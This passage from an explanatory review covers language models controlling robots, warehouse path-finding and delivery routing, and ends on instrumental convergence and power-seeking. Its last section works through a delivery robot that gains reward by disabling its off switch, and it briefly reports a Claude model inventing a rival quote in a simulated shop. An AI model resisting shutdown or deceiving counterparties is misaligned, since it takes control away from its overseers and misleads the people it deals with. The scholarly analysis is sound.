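Berman and colleagues conclude that the models learned a particular sequence of commands and are not yet general planners. The result fits that conclusion, but a model could also have chosen the right route and failed because it misjudged the robot's movements. Practice would help correct this in a short hallway, but on a long course the remaining errors would add up. Giving the models an exact table of how far each command moves the robot would show how much of the problem was planning. Testing them in a different hallway from the one they practised in would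 show whether they had learned more than a sequence.

In another task, the robot could see its goal, but invisible walls blocked the direct path, so the model had to notice that the robot was stuck and find a way around. Opus 4.7 scored 3% on this task, compared with 15% for the older Opus 4.6. It did better than Opus 4.6 at other things, including noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, where it scored 24 points higher. Anthropic ran 100 trials for each model and condition. If those trials were split across all eleven tasks, each task had only about nine, and the 12-point drop could easily be chance.

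More generally, much of the difficulty seems to have been knowing where the robot was and which way it was facing. A compass reading, which gave the robot's direction in degrees, improved the overall score in every set-up the researchers tested. A camera behind and above the robot added 10.7 points to Mythos Preview's score and tended to help in tasks where the models had to keep track of the robot's position, including the one with invisible walls.

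### More reasoning and less memory

Reasoning before answering made a huge difference to how well language models solved planning-competition problems, but it usually didn't when they controlled robots. Opus 4.6's navigation scores varied by no more than 2.6 points whether it used no reasoning, a fixed reasoning budget or the maximum. Reasoning also made no major difference to any Claude model's performance with the robot arm.

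Mythos Preview was an exception, scoring 40.2 in navigation at a low reasoning setting and 54.1 at the highest. Some of that gap may be due to the low setting, which scored worse than every other setting, including no reasoning, on almost every model that had it.

One plausible reason for the contrast is that a PDDL file contains every fact the model needs, so more reasoning can improve the plan. If a model has misjudged the distance to a plate, reasoning for longer from that error won't help. Longer reasoning also takes time; at high reasoning settings, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically needed 15 to 60 seconds per turn.

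In one experiment with the arm, the researchers removed most of each model's memory, keeping only the first ten turns and the latest six or twelve. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some models improved. The models seem to have relied mainly on what had just happened.

Some robots still need long memories. An image of a kitchen counter shows almost all the information a robot arm needs, but a robot walking around a building has to remember corridors it can no longer see.

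### When to overrule a trained controller

The researchers also paired the chat models with a VLA called MolmoAct. MolmoAct proposed each arm movement, and the chat model could accept it, change it or replace it. Every model did far better this way than under direct control.

On the 40 standard tasks, though, every model did worse than MolmoAct working alone. Mythos Preview, the strongest model, did worse as a supervisor than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it too often replaced movements that would have worked.

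The researchers then created three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't complete in any of its trials. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro all did better, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant share of the tasks. Each model had just 36 attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Whether such a supervisor is worth having depends on how often the robot faces unfamiliar tasks. Suppose a VLA succeeds at 80% of familiar tasks and no unfamiliar ones, and adding a chat model changes these figures to 70% and 20%. The chat model improves the overall success rate only if more than a third of the tasks are unfamiliar.

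A supervisor that could tell the two kinds of task apart would avoid most of this trade-off. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 showed some of this ability, accepting MolmoAct's proposals much less often on the new tasks. The older Opus 4 and 4.1 accepted them about equally often whether or not MolmoAct was competent.

### A real robot in the office

The researchers ran too few trials on the physical Go2 to calculate reliable success rates, but the failures resembled those in simulation. In one test, the robot had to find an overturned table that was about 25 feet behind the robot and marked with a large blue X. Many models stopped the robot more than a metre short. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast saw the table reflected in a glass door and sent the robot charging towards the glass until someone stopped it.

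Opus 4.6 had a green crosshair in the centre of its camera image to help it steer. It detected a small trash can, inferred that the can was out of the way because it was left of the crosshair, and walked the robot into it. The can caught on the robot's leg, and the robot dragged it for a couple of metres before the researchers intervened.

No model completed a loop of the office corridors using the camera alone, despite the researchers' various attempts to help. The plan only required following the corridor and turning at each corner, but some models couldn't tell when the robot was passing an opening. Others concluded too early that it had entered the next corridor, so they turned again and went the wrong way. Gemini Robotics has a similar problem when its orchestrator ends a step too early, but the consequences are worse in the corridor test because each mistake changes the camera's next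 view.

In *Project Fetch: Phase Two*, published a month earlier, Anthropic reported that its latest models also struggled to move a beach ball precisely with the same kind of robot.

### Programs built from smaller pieces

Researchers outside Anthropic have studied one of these interfaces, code, in more detail. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to write programs for simulated robot arms. The seven tasks included lifting a cube, wiping up a spill and passing an object from one arm to another.

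The researchers varied how much of the work ready-made commands did. With a high-level command, picking up a cube might take one line. Without it, the program has to do something like this:

```
mask   = find_in_image("red cube")
point  = locate(mask, depth_image)
joints = solve_arm_position(point)
move_to(joints)
close_gripper()
```

Success rates fell steadily as the researchers removed the high-level commands. This is good evidence that some earlier successes with robot-control code owed a lot to the people who wrote the commands. Even with only the lower-level commands, separate software still handles much of the task by recognising the cube and calculating the joint angles.

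People using the same pieces wrote programs that succeeded 88.5% of the time on average, and no model matched them in a single attempt. The comparison favours the people because they were seven of the study's authors, each with at least two years of experience programming robots, and they could test and correct their programs before the final trials.

Most of the models did better when they could read the output and error messages from their programs and try again. They improved further when a second model described in words what had changed in the scene. With both kinds of feedback, models using the smaller pieces could do as well as models using the high-level commands.

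The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* describes a system the researchers built from these findings. The system also generates nine candidate programs at a time and saves useful functions for later, as Voyager did in Minecraft. Without extra training, it matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks.

The two studies got different results with images. In *CaP-X*, models did worse when given raw camera images along with text from their programs than when given the text alone. In Anthropic's tests, replacing images with descriptions helped older Claude models but slightly hurt Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The newest Claude model in *CaP-X* was Opus 4.5, so the results may differ because newer models are better at reading images. The tasks also differed in that a model writing a whole program has to connect an image to many lines of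 code, while a model controlling the robot directly chooses only the next movement.

### GPT-6 Astra and newer Claude models

Two months after Anthropic published its results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did much better than earlier chat models at directly controlling robot arms. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, tested it on 42 simulated tasks from RoboDojo, a benchmark with public results for 40 trained robot models. Astra chose where each hand should go, and ordinary software worked out the joint movements. The table shows average success rates in per cent, with DM0.5, the best trained model, for comparison.

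| Type of task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 0.0 | 30.5 | 11.0 |
| Precision | 0.0 | 4.0 | 16.8 |
| Long tasks | 0.0 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Memory | 1.7 | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| Open-ended instructions | 2.8 | 31.0 | 2.1 |
| Average | 0.9 | 22.5 | 19.3 |

Astra and GPT-5.5 used the same interface, so the interface can't explain Astra's improvement over GPT-5.5. The comparison with the trained models is less even, because Astra also received a description of each task and how the benchmark scored it.

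Astra's lead came from tasks where the hard part was understanding the instruction. It arranged number blocks to make the largest number in 60% of attempts, while no trained model succeeded in more than 5%. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best trained model. In one failed attempt, it knocked over the tower while reaching for the next block.

Zhang and colleagues stopped their tests on real robots after Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands, some of which damaged the equipment.

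Astra may be more useful when a trained controller handles the details. The Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports a 48% success rate on selected RoboDojo tasks when Astra worked with π0.5, Physical Intelligence's VLA. Astra succeeded 92% of the time in a test of following navigation instructions. *VICTR* (2026) likewise found that Astra was a capable high-level planner for robot arms and that physical execution was the bottleneck.

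A newer Claude model has also done much better than 5.5%, though on different tasks. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, the company Robocurve had models control a pair of real arms in five hazardous tasks, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of the 80 trials in which it attempted the task, and Astra completed 60 of 97. MolmoAct2, a newer version of the VLA in Anthropic's study, completed 6 of 71. With only five tasks, the test gives little indication of how well the models would do in a kitchen.

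The difference between answering in text and acting remains large even in recent Claude models. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (December 2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues tested the five latest generally available models in six everyday situations. When the researchers described a situation in text, the models nearly always responded safely and honestly. When the models controlled a simulated robot in the same situation, they often failed to understand what was around them. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so this isn't an estimate of how often it would happen in a real home.

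## Moving goods: warehouse fleets, delivery routes and supply decisions

Chat models have only recently become any good at controlling robots, but organisations have used software to plan the movement of goods for decades. In 1991, the US military introduced the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, or DART. It helped staff schedule the transport of people and supplies and quickly check whether a plan was feasible, but the staff still made the decisions. According to a widely repeated claim, by 1995 DART had saved as much money as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had spent on AI in the previous 30 years.

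Most software that directs warehouse robots and plans delivery routes still works without a language model. It has to coordinate hundreds of vehicles, often within a second, and one bad instruction can cause a collision.

### Two robots in a corridor

Researchers call the warehouse problem multi-agent path finding. *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings* (2024) represents the floor as a graph, a set of points joined by links. Each robot has a starting point and a goal, and at every time step it either moves to a neighbouring point or waits. Two robots may not occupy the same point at the same time or swap places along a link in a single step.

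Suppose robot A has to go from point 1 to point 5 of this corridor, and robot B has to go from 5 to 1:

```
1 – 2 – 3 – 4 – 5
        |
       bay
```

Each robot alone would need four steps. If both set off at once, they collide at point 3 after two steps. If B started at point 4 instead, the robots would reach points 2 and 3 after one step and would then have to swap places. The solution is for one robot to use the bay:

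| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 1 | 2 | 3 | bay | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Robot B | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A takes six steps and B takes five, for a total of 11.

Conflict-based search is a standard way to find the plan with the lowest total. It first plans each robot's shortest path, ignoring the other robots, which here gives a total of 8. It then finds the collision at point 3 at time 2 and makes two copies of the problem, one that bars A from being there at that time and one that bars B. In each copy, the search replans only the robot with the new restriction, then continues with whichever copy has the lowest total.

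In the first copy, A waits for one step, which raises the total to 9. A is then at point 2 when B is at point 3, and they need to swap places, so the search splits that copy too. It continues until the copy with the lowest total has a collision-free plan.

This plan is guaranteed to be optimal. Every collision-free plan satisfies at least one of the two restrictions, so splitting the problem never loses a solution. Restrictions also can't shorten a robot's shortest path, so a copy's total never exceeds that of its best collision-free plan.

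Guaranteeing an optimal plan takes a lot of computation in a crowded warehouse. Each collision can double the number of copies of the plan, so 20 collisions could produce more than a million. Planning for all the robots together is no easier. If each of 100 robots can move in four directions or wait, there are 5¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹, combinations for a single step. Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026) say in *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* that optimal solvers such as conflict-based search do not scale to hundreds of robots. An optimal plan would also go out of date quickly because new orders keep arriving.

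Large fleets therefore use faster methods that don't guarantee the best plan. One of the best known, priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), plans one step at a time. The robot with the highest priority chooses its best next point. If another robot is standing there, that robot inherits the high priority and has to find somewhere to go. If it can't, the first robot tries its next choice.

PIBT is fast, but its basic form fails in the corridor. If A has priority, it pushes B back to point 5 and then stops at point 4, and neither robot can pass. Using the bay means moving away from the goal, which PIBT never ranks as the best next step.

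### The League of Robot Runners

The League of Robot Runners, a public competition, is a good test of these planners. At each step, its robots can move forward on a grid, turn 90 degrees or wait. In 2023, the organisers gave each robot a new goal whenever it reached its current one, and ranked teams on ten hidden problems. In the combined track of the 2024 competition, the planner also had to assign tasks to the robots.

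Eder and colleagues reran that track's top two entries on five problems, allowing one second of computation per step. All five problems used the same map, which has 819 free cells. The table shows the average number of tasks completed per time step, calculated from their totals.

| Robots | Share of free cells occupied | No Man's Sky | Kitty Knight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| 200 | 24% | 2.01 | 2.03 |
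| 400 | 49% | 2.98 | 2.45 |
| 700 | 85% | 2.61 | 1.28 |
| 800 | 98% | 1.58 | 1.03 |

Beyond a certain point, adding robots reduced the number of tasks the fleet completed. With 800 robots, only 19 cells were empty, and No Man's Sky completed about half as many tasks per step as it did with 400. The choice of planner also mattered much more on crowded floors. The entries No Man's Sky and Kitty Knight were nearly equal with 200 robots, but with 700, No Man's Sky completed twice as many tasks.

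On the grid, every move takes exactly one step, whereas a real robot has to accelerate, brake and sometimes slow down behind another one. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, notes that methods of this kind often perform well with simplified robots but struggle to scale when the robots are realistic.

### DeepFleet: predicting traffic

Amazon has deployed more than a million robots across over 300 facilities. Some carry shelves of goods to workers, and others take packages to the right chute. According to Amazon Science's *Predicting congestion in fleets of robots*, planning all the robots' paths together would take far too long. Instead, each robot's path planner can use a forecast of where traffic will build up.

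A trained network can make such a forecast much more quickly than a simulation of the fleet could. According to a company text reprinted in Logistics Matters' *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets*, the fleet already uses all its available computing time to improve its plans, which leaves none for accurately simulating a couple of thousand robots faster than real time.

DeepFleet is a set of four such networks. They use the robots' recent positions, headings, goals and loads to predict whether each robot will next move forward, turn, load, unload or wait. The robot-centric model learned much as a language model does, by predicting each recorded action from the history before it. The researchers forecast a whole minute by feeding the networks' predictions back in as input.

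The researchers tested the networks on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that they had kept out of training.

| Model | What it looks at | Parameters | Robot-hours of training data | Average position error | Error in predicted delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | each robot and its nearest neighbours | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | each robot and the whole floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
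| Image-floor | the floor as a picture, one pixel per location | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | the floor as a graph of linked points | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

Delay here is the share of travel time that robots lose to other robots. If a trip takes 100 seconds but would take 80 on an empty floor, the delay is 20%. For that trip, an error of 3.4% means a prediction of about 19.3% or 20.7%, while the image-floor model's error would mean a prediction of about 57%.

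The robot-centric model did best on most measures, although the robot-floor model was better at predicting when robots would load and unload. Since the models differed in size and training data as well as design, the comparison can't show exactly how much each design choice mattered. Still, the graph-floor model easily beat an image-floor model with about 70 times as many parameters, which is good evidence that representing a warehouse as an image works badly.

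The robot-centric model predicts an action for each robot, and an ordinary program then enforces the rules of the warehouse floor. The program checks whether the points the robot needs are free, and makes the robot wait if another one has already reserved any of them.

These networks also predict traffic under Amazon's existing planners, so they aren't planners themselves. A forecast that an aisle will be blocked is useful only if other software can find a better route, and rerouting many robots could make the forecast wrong. The paper presents the networks as a basis for future work on congestion forecasts, routing and rescheduling.

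Amazon says that DeepFleet will improve its robots' travel time by 10%. Its announcement describes no test or comparison behind this figure, and the paper reports only prediction accuracy. In a published simulation of a sorting centre, a different Amazon congestion model increased the number of packages handled by 4.4%, but that result doesn't support the 10% claim for DeepFleet.

Amazon may be able to improve DeepFleet considerably with more data. In the paper's experiments, larger models made better use of larger datasets. According to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*, the company has billions of hours of robot navigation data, and the robot-centric model used only about 5 million hours.

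### UPS and its drivers

Most goods leave the warehouse in a vehicle with a human driver, who can ignore the plan. The American delivery company UPS had to deal with this when it built ORION (On Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation), which tells drivers the order in which to visit customers. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes how the company developed the system.

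A typical UPS driver makes 140–160 stops a day, some of which must be made within a time window. Finding the best order is a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of places. There are about 6 × 10²⁶² possible orders for 150 stops, so UPS's routing software, ORION, searches for a good route and doesn't guarantee the best one. It also has to be quick, because UPS knows exactly which packages are in a van only when loading finishes, and the driver leaves right away. One wasted minute per driver per day would cost the company about $15 million a year.

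A team drove the first version's routes by car for several months and concluded that UPS drivers couldn't use them. The routes changed too much from day to day and ignored how workers had loaded the van, so drivers would have wasted time looking for packages. Some business customers would have received their deliveries late in the afternoon, when the driver was supposed to be collecting packages from them. The maps also showed some customers in the wrong place.

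Drivers already knew how to avoid many of these problems, for example by staying away from a school when children were leaving. But UPS had few written rules for what made a good route. The developers spent months building routes by hand and eventually decided to use the "base route", the regular path that the company's engineers had designed for each area.

In the new version, each customer has a usual range of positions along the route, based on past deliveries. ORION can go outside this range, but it pays a penalty for doing so. In simplified form, it minimises

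total cost = travel + waiting + lateness penalties + penalties for unusual positions.

Suppose a customer is normally between the 3rd and 10th stop, and each position outside that range adds a $0.50 penalty. Making the customer the 12th stop would add $1. ORION will make the change if it saves $3 in travel, but will keep the familiar order if it saves only 60 cents. (These amounts are made up.) The developers also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets, because these make accidents more likely.

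UPS spent about $295 million developing and deploying ORION, which had saved it $320 million by December 2015. The company expected to save $300–400 million and 100 million miles of driving a year once all 55,000 US drivers were using the system. The reduction in driving is only about 7 miles per driver per working day. A group that had no stake in the project and reported to UPS's chief financial officer verified the benefits. This is better evidence than a developer's own estimate, but the group was still part of the company, and the yearly figures were projections.

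Some of the savings may have come from changes made alongside the algorithm. Before a route could use ORION, UPS spent an average of six days correcting its maps and data and training people. Local planners also used the system's output to assign packages to vans more accurately and to improve the base routes.

UPS tried to persuade drivers as well as instruct them. According to Transport Topics' *UPS Debuts Route-Optimization Software Orion*, UPS challenged senior drivers to beat the system during early trials. Every driver also had to take two simulated ORION rides in their own van before using it. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers could still do better than ORION, either because its data was incomplete or because people can make judgements that a computer can't. Staff could send a questionable route to the developers by pressing a key, and the developers used these reports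 to correct the data and improve the algorithm.

Near the end of the US rollout, Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* reported that the route stayed fixed after the van left, although UPS intended to change this. Drivers saw only the order of the stops, but could look at a map of the route at a kiosk beforehand. ORION's planning was therefore open-loop. If a road closed at noon, the system didn't calculate a new order, and the driver had to decide what to do.

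### Turning a question into a problem for a solver

Planning software can be hard to use for people who don't know its mathematics. A manager who wants to know what a warehouse closure would cost may have to ask an engineer to change the problem and run it again. Microsoft's OptiGuide uses a language model to translate such questions for the software. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (2023) explains that the aim was to work with optimisation software rather than replace it. Microsoft used the system when deciding where to deploy servers for its Azure cloud service.

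Here is a small example of how this works. A company has to send 100 pallets to a customer. Each pallet costs €4 to ship from Hamburg, which can supply up to 70, and €6 from Rotterdam, which can supply up to 100. If H and R are the numbers shipped from each city, the solver has to

minimise 4H + 6R, subject to H + R = 100, H ≤ 70 and R ≤ 100.

The cheapest plan is to send 70 pallets from Hamburg and 30 from Rotterdam, for €460. A manager then asks what would happen if Hamburg lost half its capacity. The language model should change H ≤ 70 to H ≤ 35. The solver then returns a new minimum of €530, and the language model generates an explanation that the loss would add €70 to the cost.

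The solver guarantees the lowest cost for the problem it receives, but that may not be the problem the manager meant. If the language model mistakenly took half of the 100 pallets and wrote H ≤ 50, the solver would correctly return €500. That number looks sensible, so the manager would have little reason to doubt it. For this reason, it helps to show people the changed constraint along with the answer.

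The 2025 survey *Large Language Models in Operations Research* reports that OptiGuide was over 90% accurate in Microsoft's use. That is impressive for a system based on GPT-4, though up to one answer in ten could be wrong. Newer models would probably make fewer translation errors, but the solver's guarantee still wouldn't cover the ones they made.

### Deciding how much to order

Companies also need to decide how much stock to order, and a simple formula often works well. A common method is to top up to a fixed target,

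S = d × L + z × σ × √L,

where d is the average daily demand, σ is its standard deviation, L is the number of days the stock has to last, and z sets how cautious the company is. With average demand of 100 a day, a standard deviation of 20, five days to cover and z = 1.645, which prevents a shortage about 95% of the time if demand follows a bell curve, the target is about 574.

The company then orders 574 units minus those in stock and on the way. With 150 in stock and 350 on the way, it should order 74. An agent that leaves out the expected delivery will order 424, a mistake similar to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's over-ordering in Vending-Bench.

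In a supply chain, one company's mistake affects the next. Suppose a shop and its wholesaler each keep three weeks' worth of stock, and weekly sales rise from 100 to 110. The shop orders 110 units to replace what it sold and another 30 to raise its stock, making 140. If the wholesaler thinks demand has risen to 140, it will order 140 plus another 120 for its own stock, so a 10% rise in sales leads to a 160% rise in the wholesaler's order.

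A language model managing the wholesaler's stock could avoid this by asking the shop why its order had grown. It could also read an email about a late shipment and update the number of days in the formula. Language models are better suited to these jobs than to the arithmetic, which ordinary software does reliably.

### Assistants on the warehouse floor

Amazon has started to use language models to connect warehouse staff with planning software. In October 2025, it announced Project Eluna. Greenawalt (2025), in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna*, an article on Amazon's website, describes Eluna as "agentic AI", but the system advises warehouse operators on their decisions. A company announcement is weak evidence that the advice is good. The article also introduced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms. Amazon had stopped using Blue Jay in its operations by February 2026.

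In June 2026, Amazon presented a new version of Proteus, a wheeled robot that moves heavy carts. BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026) reports that the robot can respond to conversational requests. Workers previously needed special software to give it a job. According to Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*, an Amazon vice president said the robot now works out "the priority, the route, the timing" for itself. But Amazon was still testing the system in its laboratories and planned to start using it in Europe in the first half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it works in a busy warehouse.

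### Language models that write planners

Using a language model to direct every robot in a fleet would be much riskier. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed a third of the delivery tasks in the Transport planning domain, and Eder and colleagues note that language models asked for each robot's next move have performed poorly beyond small, simplified problems. Even a very reliable model might not be good enough. If 1,000 robots each made one move per second, and 99.99% of the moves were safe, the fleet would still make 360 unsafe moves an hour.

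Eder and colleagues instead had language models write the planner. A coding agent changed the program, tested it in simulation, looked for the cause of any problems and tried again, with occasional direction from people. The finished program runs without a language model, so it makes decisions quickly and people can test it before using it.

On the League of Robot Runners problems, the researchers gave OpenAI's Codex Astra some existing planners to start from. In its first attempts on the map with 800 robots, the robots got stuck after 54 tasks. It raised this to about 2,400 tasks by making waiting robots turn in advance towards their next move, and to more than 4,000 by simulating a short way ahead before choosing. After 42 hours and about $700 in model fees, its planner beat the better of the two competition entries by 7–11% on four of the problems and by 35% on the most crowded one.

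The agent developed the planner on the same map the researchers used for this comparison, so the gains may be smaller on other maps. When the researchers recalibrated the planner for a new layout, it completed nearly as many tasks as on the original map.

The researchers also worked with KNAPP, a company that builds automated warehouses. In a detailed simulation of one warehouse with 65 robots, a second planner completed 775 orders an hour, 59% more than the 488 completed by KNAPP's own software. Four of the ten researchers work for KNAPP, so they had little reason to make its software look bad. This planner also outperformed KNAPP's software in five other simulated warehouses, but those comparisons aren't fair because KNAPP hadn't tuned its software for them.

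The researchers required a mathematical guarantee as well as speed from this second planner. Under stated assumptions, robots never collide, and they complete every accepted goal in finite time unless someone withdraws or replaces it. The planner achieves this with two layers. The upper layer suggests moves that should keep traffic flowing. The lower layer allows a move only if it causes no collision and leaves a way to bring every robot back to a set of safe positions. If the oldest goal takes too long, the planner stops normal traffic, returns the robots to those positions and moves them like the pieces of a sliding puzzle until the delayed robot gets through.

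The first version followed the guarantee so strictly that it moved the robots almost one at a time and completed hardly any orders. Throughput rose to about 350 orders an hour when the agent found a safe way for robots to move at the same time, and further changes more than doubled that rate. The agent could try risky ideas in the upper layer because the lower layer would block any move that could cause a collision or leave the robots permanently stuck.

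This guarantee is much stronger than a good average in testing, because it covers situations that never came up in the simulation. But it applies only to a mathematical model of the warehouse. If a robot breaks down in an aisle and the model doesn't include breakdowns, the proof no longer applies, and someone may have to move the robot. The planner may also be hard to maintain. Eder and colleagues say the coding agents added so many closely connected rules that developers struggle to check or change the programs.

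## Why planning raises questions of autonomy

A main attraction of planning agents, such as DreamerV3 in Minecraft, is that people can set a goal without working out every step. But an agent that picks steps for their results may pick one its developers would have forbidden, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it invented a rival quote to get cheaper soda for its simulated shop.

Developers can often forbid a bad step once they have seen it. Some unwanted steps are harder to prevent because they may help with almost any goal, so changing the goal doesn't remove the reason to take them.

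### Steps that help with almost any goal

A robot that delivers packages and a robot that waters plants have different goals, but both need electricity, and both fail if someone switches them off halfway. Philosophers call goals such as getting electricity and staying switched on "convergent instrumental goals". They are instrumental because they serve another goal, and convergent because agents with very different final goals have a reason to pursue them. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) names Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom as the idea's most prominent advocates. The goals they propose include staying in operation, keeping the same final goals, and gaining resources or information. Most of these give an agent more power to reach whatever final goal it has.

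The argument that connects this idea with planning has four steps:

1. A planning agent compares actions by how much it expects them to help with its goal.
2. Some actions, such as getting more resources or preventing an interruption, help with a wide range of goals.
3. These actions often cost time or effort now and pay off later, so they are worth more to an agent with a longer horizon.
4. A capable agent with a long horizon may therefore take them even if its goal is harmless and nobody intended it to.

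The argument needs more premises to get from there to a catastrophe, and Tarsney identifies two. The first is that before developers release an agent, they can't be very confident that training has removed the tendency. The second is that an agent with superhuman abilities that values power would be extremely dangerous. Someone could accept all four steps and still reject either premise.

### An off switch and a longer horizon

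Suppose a delivery robot earns a reward of 1 per delivery and makes one delivery an hour. After each hour, there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off, which ends all later reward. The robot could instead spend the first hour disabling the switch.

```
first hour
├── deliver (+1)
│     ├── 90%: stays on, same risk next hour
│     └── 10%: off, no more reward
└── disable the switch (0)
      └── deliver every hour until the end
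```

If the robot leaves the switch alone, the average number of deliveries over T hours is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ᵀ⁻¹ = 10 × (1 − 0.9ᵀ).

If it disables the switch, it makes T − 1 deliveries.

| Horizon in hours | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| 6 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 99 |

With a horizon of five hours or less, the robot does better if it leaves the switch alone. From six hours on, disabling the switch is better, and the advantage grows with the horizon. This is only because the robot can't deliver anything while it is off. It gets no reward for staying on, and the result doesn't depend on a survival instinct.

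If the task has no fixed end, the discount factor γ takes the place of the horizon. Disabling the switch then gives the agent more reward whenever γ is above about 0.76.

An agent can choose to disable its off switch only if one of its available actions would do so, it can predict that effect, and its objective counts later rewards. A classical planner can't choose an action that is missing from its PDDL file, but a language model that can run commands on a computer has too many possible actions for anyone to list.

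### How many goals favour staying on

The numbers in the example are made up, and some goals would favour switching the robot off. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what is best for most goals. They worked with Markov decision processes in which a reward function gives every state a reward, and defined the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

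V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can expect starting from s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, and E averages the result over randomly chosen reward functions. A state therefore has high power if an agent there could do well at many different goals.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is permanently off can only get the "off" state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. A robot that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power would be 9/10.

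Turner and colleagues compare goals by counting the ways of rearranging the rewards among the states. Suppose the robot can end up off, in Paris or in London, and the rewards for these three states are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Being off is best in only two of the six possible orders. With 100 possible final states, being off would be best in 1% of orders.

The general theorem applies whenever one set of final states contains a copy of another. Steering towards the larger set is then optimal for at least half of the rearrangements of rewards in which the two sets differ. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who runs into a ghost stays on the "game over" screen, while a player who survives can reach thousands of other outcomes. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most ways of assigning rewards, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

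The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that its policy is optimal. The result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so losing an hour at the start doesn't change the average. The count gives equal weight to all rearrangements, although developers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it may still be hard to find a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also say that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

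An optimal agent doesn't always choose the action that leads to more power. In one example, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second action is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. The more powerful state gives access to an extra destination, but passing through it delays an agent that is going somewhere else.

### From useful to likely

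Philosophers have questioned how much this kind of result predicts. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supposes that an agent's desires are random and asks which choices standard decision theory would favour. He finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping the same desires, and towards choices that leave more options open later. These biases can conflict, and when commenters asked about particular decisions, Gallow answered that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out". The bias towards keeping the same desires is also in dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

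Tarsney defends part of the original idea. He uses decision trees in which only the final outcome counts, instead of Turner and colleagues' rewards at every step. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but only in a limited sense, because many options can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

Suppose one route gives a 60% chance of being able to deliver a package to any of ten cities and a 40% chance of losing it, while a safer route guarantees a choice between two of those cities. The risky route is usually better for an agent that earns a reward in only one of the ten cities, but the safe route is better for an agent that earns the same reward in all of them, so neither route gives more power in general. A route that guaranteed a choice of all ten cities would be at least as good as the other two for either agent.

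Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, it is least predictive for the agents people use now, such as one running a shop.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. Bostrom's definition combines the two. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) clarifies the difference by pointing out that agents have several goals and don't always sacrifice the others for one. An agent might gain a lot from disempowering humanity and still not do it, because it also cares about what would happen to people.

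The usefulness of an action is not enough to predict whether an agent will take it, because the agent's other goals may count against it. The outcome depends on how much weight those goals have. Suppose the delivery robot loses 50 points for disabling its switch. With a horizon of 50 hours, disabling the switch gains only about 39 deliveries, so the robot leaves it alone. With a horizon of 100 hours, the gain is 89, so the robot disables the switch despite the penalty. A rule forbidding the action would work at any horizon, but it would have to cover every way of disabling the switch.

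### Agents that nobody can test safely

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed regulation to address these concerns in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*. The five co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers.

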